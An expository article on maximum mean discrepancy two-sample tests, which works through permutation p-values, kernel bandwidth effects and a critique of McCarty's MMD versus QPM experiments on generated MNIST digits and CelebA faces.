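# Why kernel two-sample tests can miss differences between real and generated images

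## Two-sample tests and the maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of samples could come from the same probability distribution. Kernel two-sample tests use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two data points. The best known uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that can be estimated from pairwise similarities alone. Researchers use the MMD to compare gene-expression data from different laboratories, and to train image generators and evaluate their output.

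With a suitable kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, so with enough data the test should detect any difference. In *Quantum-inspired probability metrics define a complete, universal space for statistical learning*, McCarty (2025) used the test to compare 1,000 photographs of faces with 1,000 generated ones, many of them full of bizarre artefacts. Any viewer could have told the two sets apart, but the average p-value was about 0.23, above the usual 0.05 threshold for declaring a difference.

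### Images, hypotheses and errors

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for brightness or three for colour. The simplest way to prepare an image for a statistical test is to list these numbers in a fixed order. The list is a point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so its pixel space has 784 dimensions. CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers when scaled to 64 × 64 pixels in colour. The distance between two images in pixel space is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

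Real photographs come from some unknown distribution P over this space. A generator, a program that turns random numbers into images, defines a second distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, lay out the procedure, the tester first chooses a level, then computes a statistic from the two sets of samples, then finds the p-value, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is low enough. The level is the allowed probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.)

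Power is the probability that a test rejects when the two distributions differ in a stated way. It depends on the pair of distributions and the sample size. A tester can keep the rate of false rejections below 5% for all distributions at once, but Schrab (2025) explains in *A Unified View of Optimal Kernel Hypothesis Testing* that nobody can put a similar limit on the rate of missed differences across all pairs of distributions. Unlike a rejection, a failure to reject therefore comes with no guarantee about error rates unless the tester knows something about the test's power.

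### From a kernel to a distance between distributions

Formally, a function k(x, y) is a kernel if some feature map φ turns data points into vectors in such a way that k(x, y) is always the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The feature space may have infinitely many dimensions. That causes no trouble, because the calculations need only the values of k. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

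where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two points and the bandwidth σ sets how fast the similarity falls as they move apart. With σ = 1 the kernel equals 1 for identical points, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

The standard account of the MMD is that of Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It begins with functions. Take a function f that assigns a number to every image, average it over P, average it over Q, and subtract. If P and Q are the same, the difference is zero for every f. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class produces:

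MMD(P, Q) = the maximum over allowed f of [ E f(x) − E f(y) ],

where E stands for the average, x comes from P and y from Q.

The maximum mean discrepancy depends on which functions are allowed. The class of all bounded continuous functions can separate any two different distributions, but it is useless with finite data. If two sets have no image in common, some function in this class equals 1 on the first set and −1 on the second, even when both sets come from the same source. Gretton and colleagues therefore restrict the class to functions that the kernel generates. These are weighted sums of kernel functions, f(t) = a₁k(z₁, t) + a₂k(z₂, t) + …, together with their limits, and they form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each has a length, or norm, and the allowed functions are those with norm at most 1. For a Gaussian kernel, functions that oscillate quickly have a large norm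 relative to their height, so limiting the norm keeps the allowed functions smooth.

This restriction also removes the need to search for the best function. In the feature space, each distribution has an average feature vector, μ(P) = E φ(x) and μ(Q) = E φ(y). The difference between the averages of f is the inner product of f with μ(P) − μ(Q). Among vectors of length at most 1, the one that points along μ(P) − μ(Q) makes that inner product largest, and the maximum is simply the length of μ(P) − μ(Q). Squaring the length and multiplying out gives

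MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are two independent draws from P, and y and y′ two independent draws from Q. In words: the average similarity within the first distribution, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across.

In practice, we have two sets of samples, X and Y, instead of the distributions themselves. Let A be the average of k over all pairs of different points in X, B the same average in Y, and C the average over all pairs with one point from each set. The unbiased estimate of MMD² is then A + B − 2C. Its average over repeated samples equals the true MMD², so under the null hypothesis it scatters around zero and is often negative. The biased estimate uses the same formula but includes each point paired with itself in A and B. Schrab (2025) points out in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*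 that this version is never negative, so its square root can be used to estimate the MMD itself. McCarty used this square root.

The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to a scaling factor it is

f*(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t),

the average similarity of the point t to P minus its average similarity to Q. It is positive where P has more mass nearby and negative where Q has more. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and the same variance, a pair that a comparison of means and variances would pass as equal. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The witness function dips below zero at the centre and in both tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and rises above zero in between.

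### The permutation test

An MMD estimate of, say, 0.002 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the estimate gets by chance. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and n samples in each set, Gretton and colleagues prove that a test of level α may reject when the biased MMD estimate exceeds √(2/n) · (1 + √(2 log(1/α))), whatever the distributions are. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.154. This bound is cautious because it has to cover the worst case, and Gretton and colleagues themselves call their bounds rather conservative. When both sets come from the same distribution P, the exact distribution of the estimate depends on P, which the tester does not know.

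A permutation test gets round this by producing the chance distribution from the data:

1. Compute the MMD estimate between X and Y.
2. Pool all the samples, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the estimate between the new sets.
4. Repeat the shuffle N times and count r, the number of shuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the original.
5. Take p = (r + 1)/(N + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if p is no larger than the level.

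The permutation test requires only that the pooled samples be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every reordering of them is as probable as the one that occurred. The original estimate is then no more likely to be the largest than any shuffled one. As *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes for the MMD, the test therefore keeps its level at any sample size, without large-sample approximations. The only condition on the kernel is that its settings must not depend on which sample belongs to which set. A bandwidth fixed in advance or computed from the pooled data satisfies this.

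The added 1 in the formula counts the original arrangement among the possible ones. Without it, the test rejects too often. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) calculates the false rejection rate exactly. With 20 shuffles and a nominal level of 0.05, using r/N as the p-value gives a rate of 2/21, or about 0.095. The excess shrinks as N grows, to about a tenth of a percentage point at 1,000 shuffles. With that many shuffles, the smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/1001.

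Shuffling also takes little compute. All the similarities between pooled samples fit in one table, with four million entries for 2,000 images, and a shuffle changes only which entries count as within-set and which as between-set. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016) uses this to run the whole procedure faster than the main alternative, which approximates the chance distribution from the table's eigenvalues.

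### Four points by hand

In a small example, X = {0, 1}, Y = {2, 3}, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1. Each set contains one pair, at distance 1, so the average similarities within X and Y are A = B = 0.607. The four cross pairs lie at distances 2, 3, 1 and 2, so their average similarity is C = (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is A + B − 2C = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

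Swapping the two sets does not change the MMD, so four points can be divided into two pairs in only three distinct ways. The other two divisions mix low and high numbers, and their estimates are negative.

| Division | A + B | 2C | Unbiased estimate | Biased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.213 | 0.444 | 0.769 | 1.162 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.618 | 0.742 | −0.124 | 0.567 |
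| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.271 | 0.915 | −0.645 | 0.220 |

The observed division has the largest estimate of the three, so the exact p-value is 1/3, the smallest possible with two points in each set. Moving Y out to {1000, 1001} would not lower it, because there would still be three divisions and the observed one would still have the largest estimate. At level 0.05 this test therefore has zero power against every alternative. The smallest exact p-value is 0.1 with three points in each set, which gives ten divisions, and first falls below 0.05 with four, which gives 35. Two sets of 1,000 images have about 10⁶⁰⁰ divisions, so this limit did not affect the result on faces.

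The example also shows why step 4 counts ties. A random shuffle of the four points reproduces the observed division a third of the time. If the tester counted only estimates strictly larger than the original, r would always be 0, and 1,000 shuffles would give a p-value of 1/1001 from just four data points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the formula with ties included, and this version is valid for any number of shuffles. McCarty describes r as the number of shuffles that exceed the original distance, which is harmless when there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible divisions.

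The witness function connects the two definitions of the MMD. Before scaling, its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.73, 0.43, −0.43 and −0.73. Its average over X minus its average over Y is 1.16, the biased estimate of MMD² in the table. Its norm is √1.16, or 1.08. Dividing the function by its norm brings it within the allowed class and reduces the difference to 1.08, the biased estimate of the MMD itself.

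### The choice of estimate makes no difference to the p-value

The biased and unbiased columns of the table differ in every row but rank the divisions in the same order. This holds whenever the two sets have equal size n and k(x, x) = 1 for every point, as it is for the Gaussian kernel. Let S = A + B, and let T be the sum of k over all pairs of different points in the pooled data. Shuffling does not change T. The pairs within sets contribute n(n − 1)S/2 to it and the pairs across contribute n²C, so

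2C = 2T/n² − S(n − 1)/n.

Substituting this into both estimates gives

unbiased estimate = S(2n − 1)/n − 2T/n²

biased estimate = 2/n + 2S(n − 1)/n − 2T/n².

In both formulas S is the only quantity that changes from one shuffle to the next, and both grow as S grows. Any shuffle that beats the original on one estimate beats it on the other, r is the same, and so is the p-value. Taking the square root of the biased estimate preserves the order too. McCarty's face experiment had a Gaussian kernel and 1,000 images on each side, so the bias in the MMD estimate cannot be what hid the difference: the unbiased estimate would have given the same p-value, shuffle for shuffle. (Gretton and colleagues also offer a slightly simpler unbiased estimate for equal sample sizes, which leaves out the similarity of the first point in X to the first in Y, the second to the second, and so on. It depends on the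 order of the samples, so for that version the match is only approximate.)

The algebra also shows that, with equal sample sizes and a kernel of this kind, the permutation test checks whether images are more similar to others in their own set than they would be under random assignment to the two sets.

### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

Some kernels cannot detect certain differences between distributions, no matter how much data there is. With k(x, y) = xy on the real line, MMD² reduces to the squared difference between the two means, so it is zero for any two distributions with equal means, even if they differ in other ways. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance but, as Gretton and colleagues note, not in kurtosis, the weight of the tails.

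A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) proves that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on the difference x − y is characteristic exactly when no band of frequencies is missing from its Fourier transform. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition at every bandwidth and in any number of dimensions, including 12,288.

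The MMD test is therefore consistent, meaning that for any two fixed, different distributions and a characteristic kernel, its power tends to 1 as the number of samples grows. The theorem doesn't give a sample size that guarantees high power, and no theorem could give one that works for every pair of distributions. Gretton and colleagues show why with a construction that applies to every two-sample test. Let Q be the distribution that picks at random, with replacement, from a fixed set of n² samples from P, such as a million photographs for n = 1,000. Q is clearly different from P. But 1,000 picks from Q contain no repeats with probability about 0.61 (the paper says more than 0.63, slightly above the value that its formula approaches for large n), and 1,000 picks without repeats are equivalent to a fresh sample from P. Averaged over the choice of the million photographs, no test of level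 0.05 can therefore have power above about 0.42. With a larger set of photographs, this limit falls towards 0.05.

That limit applies to any method, and it does not explain the failure on generated faces, which a viewer can tell from photographs at a glance (though the viewer has had a lifetime of practice with faces). A second limit is specific to the MMD. For kernels like the Gaussian and any ε > 0, Sriperumbudur and colleagues construct pairs of distributions that differ substantially but have an MMD below ε. The distributions in each pair differ by a rapid ripple in the density, and the norm that keeps the witness function smooth also keeps it from responding much to the ripple. The MMD is still greater than zero, as the theorem requires, but it is too small to distinguish from chance variation between finite samples.

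The size of the MMD for a given difference between distributions depends on the kernel. Two characteristic kernels can have very different power on the same 1,000 images, so Sutherland and colleagues developed a method for choosing between them. Liu and colleagues add that for data with complex structure, such as images, simple kernels often give a small MMD between quite different distributions.

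## The MNIST and CelebA experiments

McCarty's generated faces came from a network trained to minimize the MMD between its output and real photographs, so the test measured the same quantity that training had already reduced. Two groups proposed this training method in 2015, and McCarty's experiments start from their work on handwritten digits.

### Generators trained to pass the test

A generator network computes an image from a list of random numbers. Training adjusts its parameters until the images resemble a training set, which requires a way to measure resemblance. A generative adversarial network (GAN) gets this measure from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. Keeping the two in balance takes careful tuning. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015), in *Generative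 Moment Matching Networks*, replaced the discriminator with the MMD, a fixed formula that needs no training, and called the resulting generator a generative moment matching network (GMMN).

The MNIST generator takes ten random numbers between −1 and 1, passes them through four hidden layers of 64, 256, 256 and 1,024 units, and outputs 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. In each training step, the program draws 1,000 real digits, generates 1,000 images, computes the MMD between the two sets, and changes the generator's parameters slightly to reduce it. This moves each generated image towards the real images and away from the other generated ones. The kernel weights these pulls and pushes, so an image many bandwidths away has almost no influence.

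For this reason Li and colleagues summed Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths. Their code used six, with σ² = 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, so the bandwidths σ ranged from about 1.4 to 8.9. They also found that minimizing the MMD worked better than minimizing its square, because the square flattens out near zero, which slows training.

Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015), in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, independently arrived at the same idea and described a good generator as one whose samples make a two-sample test fail to reject the null hypothesis. They used the unbiased estimate and a single Gaussian kernel. After a million training steps, which took about five hours, the generated digits still had many artefacts absent from MNIST.

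These digits nevertheless got an excellent score on the usual measure at the time, 315 against a published 225 for a GAN. The measure placed a small Gaussian bump on every generated image, added the bumps up into a density, and took the average log density at real digits held out from training. One explanation Dziugaite and colleagues gave was that the score was closely related to what training had optimized, because the squared MMD is also a squared difference between two densities of this kind.

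The GMMN scored only 147 on the same kind of measure when it worked on pixels. A second version scored 282. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The MMD compared codes instead of pixels, and the autoencoder turned generated codes into images. Li and colleagues made this change partly because the amount of data needed for a reliable MMD estimate grows with the number of dimensions, and a code has far fewer dimensions than an image.

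### From digits to colour photographs

Two years later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *MMD GAN*, trained GMMNs on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Neither the pixel version nor the autoencoder version produced meaningful images, though the output had some low-level visual features of photographs. The results were similar on CelebA and on photographs of bedrooms, but the paper omitted them. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the GMMN because it used batches of 64 images, while the original had used 1,000. With batches of 1,024, the GMMN's images improved but were still worse than those from MMD GAN.

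Li, Chang and colleagues attributed the failure to kernels that give a small MMD for two different distributions. With such a kernel, the estimated MMD will probably stay below the test's rejection threshold, so a generator can pass even when its images are not close to the data. They therefore changed the kernel during training. A second network, f, reduces each image to a short list of numbers, 64 for CelebA and 128 for CIFAR-10, and Gaussian kernels compare these lists. Training alternates between adjusting f to increase the MMD and adjusting the generator to reduce it. When the generated images pass the test under one kernel, adjusting f changes the kernel to one under which they fail.

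The MMD GAN produced sharp, varied images on both MNIST and CelebA with batches of 64. On CIFAR-10, it was compared with other models by inception score, which uses a trained vision network to rate how recognizable and varied images are. The pixel GMMN scored 3.47, the autoencoder GMMN 3.94 and the MMD GAN 6.17, while real photographs scored 11.95. In theory, f must never map two different images to the same list, or the kernel may stop being characteristic. Li, Chang and colleagues enforced this approximately with an autoencoder, but preliminary runs without the autoencoder also gave satisfactory images.

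An MMD loss can also produce good images without a learned kernel. *Inductive Moment Matching* (Zhou, Ermon and Song, 2025) uses a kernel with a fixed formula and trains one network to jump from any stage between pure noise and a clean image to any cleaner stage. The MMD compares the results of two jumps that end at the same stage but start from slightly different ones. Neighbouring starting points give similar results from the outset, so training has only a small difference to correct in each comparison. With two jumps, the generator reaches an FID of 1.98 on CIFAR-10. FID is a distance between the network features of real and generated images, and lower is better.

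Zhou and colleagues also discuss using the MMD directly to compare a jump's output with real data at the stage the jump reaches. They call this approach sound but difficult to optimize, because the starting distribution can be very far from the target. A GMMN is the extreme case because it goes from pure noise to a finished image in a single jump. Bad images from a GMMN are therefore weak evidence against the MMD as a training loss, and they don't show how well it works as a test.

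### McCarty's design and results

McCarty compared the MMD with a new distance, the quantum probability metric (QPM), which uses the same kind of kernel values but combines them differently. Each experiment used two generators with identical setups, except that one was trained to minimize the MMD and the other to minimize the QPM.

The first experiment rebuilt the GMMN for MNIST. It needed one change, because the QPM requires a kernel whose square root is also a kernel, and a sum of Gaussians does not have this property. McCarty replaced the six-Gaussian mixture with a kernel of the form

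k(x, y) = [1 + ‖x − y‖² / (2αλ²)]^(−α),

and chose α and λ to match the mixture closely. Training ran for 200 passes through 50,000 digits in batches of 1,000, or 10,000 updates. The MMD generator's digits had many visible artefacts, which further training did not remove. The QPM generator's digits looked much more like MNIST.

McCarty then ran a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles on 1,000 held-out digits and 1,000 generated ones, and repeated it for 30 batches. The MMD generator, tested with the MMD, had an average p-value of about 0.006.

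The CelebA experiment used a convolutional generator, a network that builds an image by applying the same small filters at every position. McCarty took the design from published GAN code, without the discriminator. The generator has five layers and takes 100 normally distributed random numbers as input. Training ran for 50 passes through 180,000 photographs in batches of 1,000, or 9,000 updates. The kernel was a single Gaussian, whose square root is another Gaussian, so McCarty needed no substitute. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the median distance between two photographs was about 80, and McCarty set the bandwidth to half that, about 40.

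| Images | Generator trained to minimize | Statistic used in the test | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MMD | MMD | about 0.006 |
| MNIST | QPM | QPM | 0.001 or less |
| CelebA | MMD | MMD | about 0.23 |
| CelebA | MMD | QPM | 0.001 or less |
| CelebA | QPM | QPM | 0.001 or less |

The smallest possible p-value for each test is 1/1001, so an average of 0.001 or less over 30 runs, taken literally, means that none of the 30,000 shuffles gave a distance above the original.

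All the QPM generator's faces had a clear facial structure, unlike many of the MMD generator's, though they were not photorealistic. McCarty also reports that the MMD became "similarly saturated" for bandwidths from 15 to 80, but gives no p-values for them. McCarty concludes that the MMD can be unreliable in high dimensions where the QPM is robust.

### Testing with the statistic used in training

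Training a generator on the MMD does not affect the level of the permutation test, provided that the test images are new, but it can lower the test's power. The MMD generator was adjusted 9,000 times to make this particular statistic small. Training therefore pushed it toward a distribution that is hard to distinguish from CelebA using the MMD, even though the two differ visibly.

Training can also reduce the MMD below the level a single test can detect. Each update used 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated faces, the same numbers as the test, but sampling errors in different batches partly cancel over thousands of updates. The true MMD could therefore end up small compared with the chance variation in a single test.

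The kernel values give an idea of the scale. With a bandwidth of 40, two photographs at the median distance of 80 have a similarity of e⁻², or 0.135. If this is close to the average similarity, even a perfect generator would have a biased MMD estimate of about √(2 × 0.865/1000), or 0.042, on batches of this size. A true MMD of 0.01 would raise that only to about 0.043. A training curve that levels off near 0.04 thus looks almost the same whether the generator is perfect or still has a small MMD left. (This may be what McCarty means by saturation.)

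In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, Lloyd and Ghahramani compared MNIST with the output of two older types of generative network that had not been trained on the MMD, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep belief networks. The samples looked like digits, and systematic faults were hard to find by eye. Lloyd and Ghahramani generated 3,000 samples, reduced the images to two dimensions and ran an MMD test for each digit separately. The Boltzmann machine's p-values were below 0.001 for all ten digits. The deep belief network's were too, except for the 4 (0.150) and the 7 (0.010). The witness function showed that the deep belief network produced too many digits with strokes that faded in and out.

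These tests found faults that a viewer might overlook, while McCarty's test missed obvious ones. But the two studies differ in more than the training loss. Lloyd and Ghahramani worked with digits in two dimensions, and McCarty with faces in 12,288. Training on the MMD also does not guarantee a pass, since McCarty's test easily rejected the MNIST digits from a network trained that way. Perhaps that small network, with its ten random inputs, could not bring the MMD low enough.

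A synthetic example from Lloyd and Ghahramani shows how a wrong model can pass a kernel two-sample test. They drew ten-dimensional data from four Gaussian clusters and a fifth cluster with heavier tails, then fitted a mixture of five Gaussians. The MMD test gave a p-value of 0.05, and the witness function highlighted the fifth cluster. When they fitted ten Gaussians instead, the p-value was no longer significant. A mixture of Gaussians cannot reproduce the heavy tails exactly, but this one was close enough that the test could not detect the difference with the data available.

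McCarty's appendix gives no p-value for the MMD test on the faces from the QPM generator, which had not been trained to reduce the MMD. That result would help to separate the effect of training from a general weakness of the test. If the test rejected those better-looking faces, training would be the likely reason for the p-value of 0.23. If it failed to reject them too, this kernel would seem to have little power with 1,000 images, even against a generator that had not been trained on it.

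### An average p-value of 0.23

The p-value of 0.23 is an average over 30 tests, so it has to be compared with the averages expected under the null hypothesis. McCarty instead interprets it as a failure to reject, and describes the generated faces as statistically indistinguishable from the photographs by this metric. That description would be fair if 0.23 came from a single test.

If the null hypothesis were true, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. The average of 30 independent p-values would have a standard error of 0.289/√30, or 0.053. The reported average is about five standard errors below 0.5, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. If the runs were close to independent, McCarty's 30 MMD tests taken together are strong evidence that the faces and the photographs come from different distributions.

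The 30 batches of 1,000 photographs are unlikely to be completely independent. CelebA has little more than 200,000 images, and training used 180,000 of them, which left too few to fill 30 separate batches. Either the batches shared some photographs or some of the photographs came from the training set. Sharing would hardly matter, because two random batches from a pool of 20,000 have about 50 photographs in common, and the correlation between their MMD estimates would be below 0.001.

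In the worst plausible case, all 30 runs used the same 1,000 photographs and only the generated faces changed. When two runs share one of their two sets, the sampling errors in the underlying feature-space vectors have a correlation of about 1/2. The MMD estimate is a squared length in that space, so the correlation between runs would be roughly the square of that, or about 0.25. The standard error would then rise to about 0.15, and 0.23 would be less than two standard errors below 0.5. McCarty describes the MNIST runs as using "30 distinct batches", which suggests that the dependence was much weaker.

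An average p-value does not give the power of the test either, because power is estimated from the share of runs with a p-value of 0.05 or less. An average of 0.23 could come from 30 runs with a p-value of 0.23 each, none of which would reject, or from 23 runs near 0 and seven near 1, in which case more than three quarters would reject. McCarty does not report how many of the 30 runs rejected.

The test's power can be roughly estimated by assuming that the difference between the distributions shifts the test statistic upwards and leaves it normally distributed with the same spread. An average p-value of 0.23 then corresponds to a shift of 1.04 standard deviations and a power of about 0.27, or about eight rejections in 30 runs, compared with an expected one or two if the null hypothesis were true. For the MNIST digits, the average p-value of 0.006 corresponds to a power of about 0.97.

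Under the same assumption, the shift grows in proportion to the sample size, because the chance variation in the squared MMD shrinks as 1/n. About 3,200 images on each side would be enough for a power of 0.95. CelebA had some 20,000 photographs outside the training set, and a generator can produce any number of faces, but McCarty reports no test with more than 1,000 images per side. These figures are only as accurate as the normal approximation, but they are more consistent with the test having too few images to reliably detect a small MMD than with it being unable to detect the difference at all.

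### Witness functions that vanish at infinity

McCarty instead presents the kind of functions that the kernel allows as the likely cause. Every function generated by a Gaussian kernel falls to zero at infinity. According to McCarty, this limits the witness function's reach in practice, even on a bounded domain. It would then respond to differences along only a few dimensions and miss differences in large parts of a high-dimensional space. The functions behind the QPM form a much broader class and do not have to vanish anywhere. The experiments do not test this explanation separately.

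If a kernel vanishes at infinity, a sequence of distributions on an unbounded space can spread out so that its average feature vectors approach the zero vector, which does not represent any distribution. Images cannot spread out in this way because their pixel values are bounded. With values between −1 and 1, all 64 × 64 colour images lie in a cube whose longest diagonal is about 222, less than three times the median distance between two photographs.

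The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic on this cube, so the MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions on it. The MMD may be small for some differences, but more images can make them detectable.

The results across bandwidths also count against limited reach as the main explanation. At σ = 15, two photographs at the median distance have a similarity below one in a million, so the kernel is nearly zero between typical images. At σ = 80, their similarity is 0.61, and a function built from such kernels extends over the whole data set. If limited reach were the main cause of the saturation, the larger bandwidth should have removed it, but McCarty reports saturation across the range.

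The best evidence for McCarty's broader claim is the last row of the table. The QPM generator had been trained to minimize the QPM, just as the MMD generator had been trained to minimize the MMD, yet the QPM test still detected a difference between its faces and real ones with only 1,000 images on each side. McCarty's p-values are compatible with two explanations. The QPM test may have more power against differences of this kind, or the QPM may be harder to minimize, so that its generator ended training further from the minimum and the difference was easier to detect.

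## What the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth lets the test see

McCarty's face test used a bandwidth of 40, and the MMD saturated at bandwidths from 15 to 80. Within this range, the weight the test gives each pair of images varies greatly. The table shows the kernel's value for pairs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the median distance between two photographs.

| Distance between two images | σ = 15 | σ = 40 | σ = 80 |
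|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.029 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 80 (the median) | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 120 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.011 | 0.32 |

At σ = 80, a pair of images at distance 40 counts less than three times as much as a pair at distance 120. At σ = 40, it counts 55 times as much. At σ = 15, a single pair at distance 40 adds as much to the sum as about 43,000 pairs at the median distance. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, there are about two million pairs, so the result at σ = 80 depends on the whole collection, while the result at σ = 15 depends on a small number of unusually similar images.

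### Wide bandwidths compare average images

When σ is large compared with the distances between images, the first few terms of a series approximate the kernel well:

k(x, y) = 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) + ‖x − y‖⁴/(8σ⁴) − …

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, substitute this series into the formula for MMD². The constant terms cancel, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For the next term, let m_P and m_Q be the average images of the two distributions, and V_P and V_Q their total variances, meaning the variances of all the pixels added together. The average squared distance between two independent draws is 2V_P within P, 2V_Q within Q, and V_P + V_Q + ‖m_P − m_Q‖² across. The variances cancel too, which leaves

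MMD² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖²/σ² + terms of order 1/σ⁴.

With a very wide kernel, the test compares the average real image with the average generated one. For faces, both are blurs, each made by averaging thousands of pictures pixel by pixel. If some generated faces have an eye too far to the left and others have it too far to the right, the average generated face hardly changes.

Differences in how pixels vary, singly or together, enter only at order 1/σ⁴. When the average images are equal, the leading term is

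MMD² ≈ [(V_P − V_Q)² + 2‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖²] / (4σ⁴),

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the tables of covariances between all pairs of pixels and ‖Σ_P − Σ_Q‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski derive this for Gaussian distributions. *Reference-State Bootstrap Correction and Kernel Characterization of Residual-Based Fit Indices* (2026) proves it for any two distributions with finite fourth moments, which includes all distributions of images with bounded pixel values. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the one-dimensional version of the first result to explain why the MMD loses its resistance to outliers at large bandwidths: a few extreme points can move a mean a long way.

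The table shows how quickly the balance shifts in a one-dimensional example. It compares a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to one with mean 1, and then to one with standard deviation 2.

| Bandwidth | MMD² for the change in mean | MMD² for the change in spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.00060 | 16 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1,500 |

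The fall in both columns doesn't by itself weaken the test, because multiplying every kernel value by a constant leaves the p-value unchanged, but the ratio between the columns does matter. Two finite sets from the same distribution have slightly different averages, and this chance difference contributes to the test statistic at order 1/σ². The number of samples needed to distinguish a real difference in covariance from it grows roughly as σ².

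Even with its bandwidth set to the median distance, the kernel behaves somewhat as it would with a very wide one. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used that bandwidth to compare fifteen pairs of music collections, using network features, and the kernel statistic was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times ‖m_P − m_Q‖²/σ². Ranking the pairs by MMD gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the distance between their averages would have. Expanding the kernel around the median distance instead of zero gives the same leading term multiplied by the kernel's value at the median distance, 0.61, which accounts for most of the observed factor.

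The covariance term is not negligible at the median bandwidth, but it weights different faults very unevenly. The median squared distance is roughly twice the total variance. For images that vary equally in 100 independent directions, the formula gives an MMD² of about 0.0023 for a slight loss of variety, where all the generated images lie 10% closer to the average image than they should. It gives nearly the same value, 0.0025, when the generated images have the right total variance but vary in 100 entirely wrong directions.

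### Narrow bandwidths count near-duplicates

As σ shrinks towards zero, the similarity between any two different images also approaches zero, while each image's similarity to itself stays at 1. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) point out in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* that the table of kernel values then contains no information about the data. The same is true when σ is so large that every entry is 1.

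The test becomes erratic well before that limit. With equal sample sizes, the p-value depends only on the total similarity between images in the same set, and a random shuffle puts any given pair into the same set about half the time. If σ is so small that each pair's similarity exceeds that of all more distant pairs combined, the test can reject at level 0.05 only when each of the four closest pairs has both its images in the same set. If those pairs share no images, this happens by chance about one time in 16. The other two million or so pairs have almost no influence on the decision.

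The biased estimate that McCarty used also stops responding to image quality when the kernel is close to zero between all different images, because the estimated MMD is then about √(2/1000), or 0.045. At σ = 15, a generator of random static would get about the same value as a perfect generator of faces. McCarty reports saturation at both ends of the range, possibly for different reasons. At 15 most kernel values are practically zero, while at 80 the statistic depends mainly on average images and total variance, which a generator can easily match. MNIST suits narrow kernels better because, as McCarty notes, many of its digits are nearly identical.

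With enough data, a narrow kernel can detect a difference of any shape. Cheng and Xie (2021) show in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* that for small σ, the MMD² is approximately proportional to the squared difference between the two densities, integrated over all points. But as σ shrinks, the share of pairs close enough to count falls in proportion to σ^d, where d is the number of directions in which the data locally vary. Their theory therefore shrinks the bandwidth only slowly as the sample grows. With ten such directions and smooth densities, a thousand times as many images would justify reducing σ by only about a third.

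Noise also limits how small the bandwidth can usefully be. Cheng and Xie rotated an image of a handwritten 8 by random angles, with a different distribution of angles for each set, and tested the sets with several bandwidths. They report each bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. On clean images, a bandwidth of 20 gave the highest power, above that of the bandwidth set by the median, about 70. After they added random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every pixel, the power at the smallest bandwidth, 5, fell below the power at the median bandwidth, most clearly for small images.

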